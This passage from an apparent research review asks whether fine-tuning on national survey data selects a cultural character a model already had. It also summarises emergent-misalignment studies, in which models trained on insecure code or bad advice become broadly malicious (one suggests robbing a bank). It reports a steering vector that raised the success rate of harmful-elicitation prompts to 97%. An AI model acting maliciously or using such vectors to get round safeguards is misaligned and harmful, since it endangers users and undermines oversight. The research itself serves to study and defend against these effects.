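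In study C, fine-tuning is reliably better, but by too little to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) provides a real example, in which four models did detectably better or worse on Korean puzzles than on English ones, but by at most 4.8 points, well within a margin of 10. In study D, fine-tuning is better, but the results don't show whether its advantage exceeds 2 points.

Narrow margins require a lot of data. With a standard deviation of 3, by Lakens's formula, a study needs about 20 countries for an 80% chance of confirming equivalence within 2 points when the methods are equal. A margin of 1 point would require about 77. These figures are too low because the formula treats countries as independent, and a method that works for Norway will probably work for Sweden.

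Choosing the margin is the hardest part. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points out of 100, partly because that is only about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because its groups of models were 30 to 48 points apart.

Neither margin would suit cultural scores. In Cao and colleagues' study, naming the right country instead of a random one improved the fine-tuned models' similarity by only 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a margin of 0.03, answers for the wrong country could count as equivalent to answers for the right one. A sensible margin would be a small fraction of the gain from naming the right country.

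A researcher who can't justify any margin can report the narrowest one the data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For invented study B, that would be about 1.4 points, and readers can then decide whether a difference of that size matters.

### Scores that reward middling answers

Two methods can pass an equivalence test and still produce very different answers. One reason is that many alignment scores favor answers in the middle of the scale. On a question with five options, a model that always chooses option 3 is never more than two steps from anyone's answer, so it scores at least 50 out of 100 with the formula that Luo and colleagues use.

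In another invented example, 60% of people in country A choose option 1 and 40% choose option 2. In country B, 60% choose option 5 and 40% choose option 4. One method makes the model choose option 3 for everyone. Another makes the model give country A's answers whichever country the prompt names.

| Invented method | Country A | Country B | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses option 3 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
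| Always gives country A's answers | 100 | 20 | 60 |

The two models have the same average, although one expresses almost no opinions and the other expresses strong opinions that are badly wrong for country B. The results for each country show the difference.

Sukiennik and colleagues found something similar in real models, whose answers for all 20 countries were close to the middle on nearly every dimension. Judged by distance alone, India was the best-matched country, but mainly because Indian values are close to the world average. They therefore used a deviation ratio:

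deviation ratio = country's distance from the world average / model's distance from the country

A model that gives the world average for every country has a ratio of 1, which is a useful baseline. The ratio was 1.99 for the United States but below 1 for 15 of the 20 countries, meaning that for those 15 the models were on average further off than the world average would have been.

A neutral option can also hide differences between methods. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or another. With four options and no neutral one, it preferred some of the 11 countries to others. When they added "No preference", it chose that every time, and every country scored exactly 0.50. Two methods tested only with the neutral option could therefore look identical even if the resulting models would answer a forced choice differently. A forced choice may exaggerate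 a slight preference, so it makes sense to test with and without the neutral option.

### Two methods at the same ceiling

Two methods can also tie because the model's score is already at the end of the scale. In Nguyen and Ahmad's test, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral 7B rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability whenever they gave a usable answer. If steering or fine-tuning made these models more accepting, their scores could not rise, so a method with a strong effect in that direction would look the same as one with no effect.

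The highest achievable score can be well below the top of the scale. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people of the same country, age and education disagree so much that no method could predict more than 65% of their answers from those three facts. If prompting reaches 64% and fine-tuning 64.5%, they are practically equal on this test, but one might do far better than the other with more detailed profiles. Survey error also limits the score. Researchers can estimate this limit by splitting a country's respondents into two random halves and measuring how closely the halves match, since a model can't be expected to match a sample much better than another sample from the same population does.

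Before treating similar scores as a sign that two methods work equally well, researchers should check that the survey can detect a difference they know exists. They could add a weakened version of each method, such as a prompt that names the wrong country or a model fine-tuned on a tenth of the data. If the weakened versions score about as well as the full ones, similar scores for prompting and fine-tuning are little evidence that the two work equally well.

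## Does a matching shift mean that fine-tuning picked an existing character?

A matching shift isn't enough to show that fine-tuning picked an existing character, because fine-tuning could instead teach a model new answers that happen to resemble the ones a prompt brings out. Studies of harmful and invented characters provide good evidence that training can bring out a character the model already knew, but researchers don't yet seem to have shown this for a national culture.

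The argument for selection has four steps:

1. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the model could already give any answer that a prompt brings out.
2. A prompt that names Thailand makes the model answer roughly as Thai people do.
3. Fine-tuning on Thai data makes it give about the same answers.
4. Fine-tuning therefore selected a Thai character that the model could already play.

### Gaps in the argument

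A model may give an answer only because its prompt supplied the information. *Self-Alignment* (2024) put World Values Survey answers into the prompt as examples. Ziaei's personas included each respondent's position on both axes of the cultural map, trust in others, civic engagement and religious identity. When the base model reproduced the human mix of answers with these personas, some of the information came from the survey data in the prompt.

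Abels and colleagues estimated how much each of the ten value statements in their personas contributed. All ten improved the predictions on average, but not everywhere. The statement about preferring free speech and political voice to order and stable prices improved them for Japan and Sweden but worsened them for Colombia and Puerto Rico. To find out what a model already knows, researchers need a prompt that contains almost no information about opinions, such as a country's name.

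A prompt that only names the country usually produces a partial match. GPT-4o's answers were still an average of 1.57 units from the country's position on the cultural map, so the prompt showed at most that the model could already produce part of the shift that good local training might achieve. Different answers can also produce similar averages, and most studies kept the country in the prompt when they tested the fine-tuned model, so they didn't measure how it answers by default.

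Even if the answers matched in every detail, that wouldn't show that fine-tuning picked an existing character. A model that can already play a Thai character could still learn a separate answer to each survey question from Thai data and leave the character as it was. In the earlier example with characters A and B, the share of yes answers rose from 26% to 68% either way. This is possible even when the training data contain no outside facts, as with CultureSPA, where the model wrote its own training answers. Fine-tuning could have tied those answers to particular questions without making any character more likely.

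### A case where researchers knew what the model had learned

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this uncertainty by inventing the characters. They trained models on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents, such as encyclopedia articles and stories, about a character with two unrelated traits. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the traits, and checked whether the other appeared.

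The untrained trait did appear, in 23% to 93% of answers from Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B. It appeared in none of the answers with the documents alone or the fine-tuning alone. Instructing a model to show the first trait also brought out the second, but only if the model had learned from the documents.

| Invented character | Trait that researchers trained or prompted | Other trait | Other trait after prompting | Other trait after training on two similar traits |
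|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Prefers owls | Prefers acacia trees | 56% | 0% and 9% |
| Quanquer | Likes quantum mechanics | Wants to conquer humanity | 47% | 0% and 10% |
| Ducky | Explains science like a rubber duck | Discourages human friendships | 45% | 4% and 0% |

The last column shows the results of training Qwen on a trait the documents had not mentioned, such as liking cats or eagles instead of owls. When Hahm and colleagues did this, the acacia trees appeared rarely or never, so further training in general didn't cause them to appear.

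Here prompting and fine-tuning drew on the same earlier learning. The evidence is the comparison with models that never saw the documents. No one can make that comparison for Thailand with an existing model.

Another result complicates the idea that training selects a whole character. The researchers added documents about a second character who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. After fine-tuning only on the rubber-duck style, the model recommended whisky in 64% of its answers, although no document described a character with both traits. Training seems to have brought out a chain of associated traits. Similarly, training on Thai views of the family might bring in opinions the model associates with religious conservatives elsewhere, and the resulting mixture might not match the views of anyone in Thailand.

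Training a model on text about a character also doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will make it act like that character. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes a model trained on 190 million tokens about a "Charter" of principles. The researchers then fine-tuned it on examples in which following the Charter and maximising profit led to the same action. In later tests, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. But the method worked less well for behaviours that the training data described but never demonstrated. The training also did not always generalise as the researchers expected, although the model still stated the motives it had learned when asked. A model that can describe Thai values might likewise fail to act on them.

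### What prompted and unprompted values share inside a model

If prompting and training bring out the same character, their effects inside the model should overlap. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* looked for this overlap in ten basic values, including tradition, security and power. The researchers collected answers to about 26,000 real user questions, with and without an instruction to prioritise a particular value. They built two steering vectors for each value, one from the prompted answers and one from the unprompted answers, by contrasting answers that expressed the value with answers that didn't.

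The two vectors for each value pointed partly in the same direction. To measure the effect of this overlap, the researchers removed from each vector the part that lay along the other, then steered the model with what remained. The table shows how much each vector raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores for the intended value, averaged over ten values and five languages.

| Vector added | Questionnaire, 6-point scale | Written answers, scored 0 to 10 |
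|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unprompted, without the overlap | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the overlap | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Without the overlap, both vectors lost about half their effect on written answers. On the questionnaire, the unprompted vector lost nearly three quarters of its effect and the prompted one only about a quarter.

The shared part seems to carry the meaning of the values. In a plot of the shared directions, related values such as benevolence and universalism lay close together, much as they do in a standard psychological theory of human values. The part found only in unprompted answers made the wording more varied. It involved neurons that respond to situations, such as a personal project or a setback, while neurons specific to prompting responded more to obvious keywords.

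The part found only in prompted answers was similar for all ten values, which suggests that it has little to do with any particular value. On one test, adding its average across the values to Llama 3.1 8B raised the success rate of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The rate rose from 13.3% to 97.2%. This part apparently makes the model more likely to follow instructions. That could also explain why the prompted vector did so well on the questionnaire, where following an instruction to value tradition mostly means choosing a high number.

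These results fit the idea that prompting and training can use the same internal representation of a value. But the unprompted vectors came from ordinary post-trained models, and the researchers didn't compare a model before and after fine-tuning. A value such as tradition is also much simpler than a country's opinions.

### When fine-tuning acts like a fixed vector

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* explains how to make one. A model answers the same questions when told to show a trait, such as evil, and when told to avoid it. A second model discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour. The persona vector is the difference between the first model's average activations for the two sets of remaining answers.

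In the open model OLMo-3 7B, the first usable persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The vector for evil was fully developed early, but the one for humour had barely emerged by the end. The researchers attribute this partly to how common and simple each trait is in the training text. By the same reasoning, a model might have a well-developed American character and only a rough Kyrgyz one.

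Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain how fine-tuning could be equivalent to steering with such a vector. A layer with LoRA weights computes Wx + BAx, where x is its input. If BAx is nearly the same for every input, training has in effect added a fixed vector b. If b also points along a persona vector v, so that b = αv, fine-tuning has the same effect as steering along v with strength α.

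Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning often comes close to adding a single steering vector. They fine-tuned one layer of Gemma 3 12B on several tasks. In one, they trained the model to always choose the risky option or always choose the safe one, and afterwards it could describe itself as risk-taking or cautious. They recorded the vectors that the LoRA weights added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these vectors lay along a single line, although their strength could vary. Training one steering vector from scratch, without LoRA, also worked on most of the tasks.

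The researchers suggest that training strengthens a concept the model already has. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) offers a similar explanation for why trained steering vectors nearly matched full fine-tuning in mathematics. The paper explicitly assumes that a vector can only amplify features already in the network. That assumption is the point in dispute, so the success of a fixed vector can't prove it.

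A vector also has room for new information. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 8,192 bytes, while one country's results on a 200-question survey fit into about 440 bytes. It may be hard for a network to get 200 separate answers out of one vector, but the vector's size doesn't rule it out. A better sign that fine-tuning selected an existing character would be a vector that also produces the right answers to questions outside the training data.

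### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a language model on insecure code can make it broadly malicious, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect in GPT-4o by training it on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). When someone needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

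To find the cause, the researchers broke the model's activations down into about 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after training. The one they call a "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down made the fine-tuned models behave better. Fine-tuning on just 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. We would expect such a quick recovery if the old character was still available.

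A stronger test is to find the relevant part of the model before training and block it during training. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B process the same texts twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as carefully cautious. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions that was similar across four unrelated domains. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing these directions from its activations.

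| Change to the model | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| The same, with the persona directions removed during training | 0.0% |
| The same, with random directions removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona directions added | up to 45.4% |

Nadaf's experiment is about the best evidence available that fine-tuning can depend on something the model already had, but it covers only one model. Nadaf also took the directions from a post-trained version, so they may not come from pretraining. With the directions removed, the model failed to learn even the narrow bad behaviour it was trained on. The intervention may therefore have prevented it from representing any bad character. Removing the directions after training eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment, so by then the behaviour may no longer have depended on them alone.

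Training can bring out ethical outlooks as well. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a version of Mistral 7B that had no safety training. They used answers based on one of four outlooks: consequentialism, which judges actions by their results; deontology, which stresses duties; virtue ethics; and the view that AI should be subordinate to people. They trained some models on only one kind of harmful request, such as harassment, and then measured all the models' agreement with 360 statements about ethics.

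Each model could score up to 8 points, depending on how strongly it favoured its own outlook over the other three and how it compared with the other models. The narrowly trained models scored 8 for virtue ethics, 8 for deontology, 7 for consequentialism and 5 for subordination. The original model already tended to agree with virtue ethics, so the results for the other outlooks are more informative. Del Pinal and colleagues suspect that an outlook spreads less well if it is poorly represented in pretraining, but they didn't measure how well each was represented. The training answers may have explained refusals in terms of consequences or duties, in which case the models could have learned some of the outlook directly.

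A broader study suggests that a model's existing structure explains only part of how training spreads. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four base models on one value at a time and tested them on 66 values in 11,188 dilemmas. They had first calculated a vector for each value. If two values had similar vectors, training on one was more likely to strengthen the other. The best methods reached a correlation of 0.45, and no measure of similarity that works the same in both directions could have exceeded 0.89. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave a correlation of only 0.05.

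### Training can also damage the other characters

If fine-tuning only picked an existing character, it would leave the model's other characters unchanged. Costa and Vicente tested this in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026). They asked four large models to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide in the Himalayas, and answer 30 moral questions on a scale from 0 to 5. They compared each original model with versions fine-tuned on insecure code and on secure code.

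After training on insecure code, the characters gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 73% of its answers, compared with 19% before this training and 48% after harmless training. The characters also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly. The researchers' measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code. These percentages make the change look large because the original models hardly varied at the low temperature used, and most of the variation after secure code was a single point on the scale.

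After Qwen3-235B was trained on insecure code, the differences between 1,000 characters inside the model were concentrated in fewer directions. In the last layer, the effective number of directions fell by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. This is better evidence of damage to the range of characters than the neuron overlap Zhang and colleagues measured in survey-trained models, because it compares harmful training with harmless training.

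The model's knowledge didn't measurably decline, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the results. Fine-tuning can apparently select one character while damaging others. A model trained on Thai answers might become worse at playing a Swede, even if its Thai character existed before fine-tuning.

### From harmful characters to national ones

Harmful characters are probably unusually easy for fine-tuning to pick out. Malice is common in stories and looks much the same whether the subject is medicine or money, and developers train assistants specifically to avoid it. A country's opinions on different subjects are less closely related. The two axes of the cultural map leave most of the variation in people's answers unexplained, so Thai views on divorce are of limited use for predicting Thai views on trust.

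It is also unclear whether a model has a single internal direction for Thailand. Dang and colleagues' steering vectors represented general values instead of countries, and Dao-Sy and colleagues' country vectors had little effect. Beckmann and Butlin reserve "persona" for a stable profile recognisable across conversations, and point out that a model may play many characters that don't have one. A Thai survey respondent could be one of these, a character that the model works out afresh for each question.

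The experiment closest to testing a regional culture did not find that fine-tuning selected the expected regional character. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-32B on about 100 examples in which the model named a favourite sports team. One version chose teams from the American South and the other from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern version to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal, but the two gave similar answers to nine political questions. Both differed from the original model, but without a clear political lean. For example, both increased their support for the right to bear arms but also supported abortion.

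This is hard to reconcile with the strict view that training only updates the odds of different characters. Suppose conservative characters name Southern teams 1.2 times as often as liberal ones. After 99 examples, the odds of a conservative character would rise by a factor of 1.2⁹⁹, or about 69 million. However, no real fan has 99 favourite teams, so the data may not have pointed to any believable character. Terry also suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions or may have become less coherent. Survey answers from real Thai people would give a model much better evidence about whom to imitate.

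### How to separate selection from acquisition

Researchers should first prompt the exact model they intend to fine-tune, and its base model if they can. The prompt should name the country without describing its opinions, and they should record the probability of every answer. Before training, they can then predict how the answers would shift if fine-tuning selected an existing character, so that nobody can fit the explanation to the results afterwards.

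The next step is to fine-tune the model on some topics without naming the country, and test it on others. Ziaei kept six questions for testing, but most of their topics also appeared in the training questions. A better test would leave out an entire topic, such as religion. If d(q) is the original default answer to question q, p(q) the prompted answer and t(q) the default after training, simple selection predicts

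t(q) − d(q) ≈ λ [p(q) − d(q)]

with about the same λ, between 0 and 1, for every question.

Questions that the prompted character gets wrong are especially useful for distinguishing selection of an existing character from new knowledge. In Durmus and colleagues' question about sex between unmarried adults, naming Russia raised "morally unacceptable" from 0.8% to 73.9%, far above the 31% of Russian respondents who chose it. Suppose this model were fine-tuned on Russian answers about other subjects. If selection moved its default halfway to the prompted answer (λ = 0.5), the result would be about 37%, close enough to the real figure to look like new knowledge.

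The answer "morally acceptable" would show the difference. Among Russians, 42.1% chose it, but its probability in the model was at most 32% by default and 0.5% with the prompt, so no mixture of those two characters could exceed 32%. If fine-tuning raised the default probability to about 42%, the model must have learned something new or drawn on another character. If the probability fell towards 0.5%, the model would have adopted its own mistaken idea of a Russian, which would be strong evidence that fine-tuning had picked an existing character.

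Researchers can also ask the fine-tuned model to play its old default character, for instance by giving it the original model's answers as examples. They should test characters from other countries too, as Czolgowski and Iyasele did when they checked for side effects.

*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) placed the default answers of a model called JEV on a line from its American characters at 0 to its Saudi characters at 1. The default was at 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic. If fine-tuning for Saudi Arabia only selected an existing character, the default would move towards 1 and the two ends of the line would stay in place. If the ends also moved, training would have changed the characters themselves.

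Comparing internal directions could support these tests. Researchers would measure how naming Thailand changes the original model's average activations, then how fine-tuning changes them on prompts that don't name Thailand. Some of the prompt's effect would come from following any instruction, which would make the comparison less clear. Researchers could reduce this problem by subtracting the average effect of naming many other countries.

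A low similarity between the two directions would not rule out selection. Wang, Engels and colleagues found that vectors trained for the same task with different random seeds often pointed in quite different directions. Nadaf, by contrast, found that three separately trained models shifted their activations in nearly the same direction. It is therefore probably safer to compare the resulting activations than the learned vectors, and to train each model at least twice to see how similar two runs are.

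If the similarity were high, researchers would also need to run a causal test. If fine-tuning picked an existing character, removing the Thai direction during fine-tuning should stop the default from changing, while removing random directions should not. They would also have to check that the model could still learn other things, since Nadaf's model could not learn even the narrow task.

An invented country would provide the cleanest control. Researchers could train a model on documents about a people who disapprove of divorce but readily trust strangers, then fine-tune it only on their answers about divorce, without naming the country. If the model's answers then showed more trust in strangers, and those of a copy given the same fine-tuning but not the earlier documents did not, the documents must have caused the difference. Repeating this with fewer documents would show how many a model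 needs before fine-tuning can bring out the rest of the people's values.
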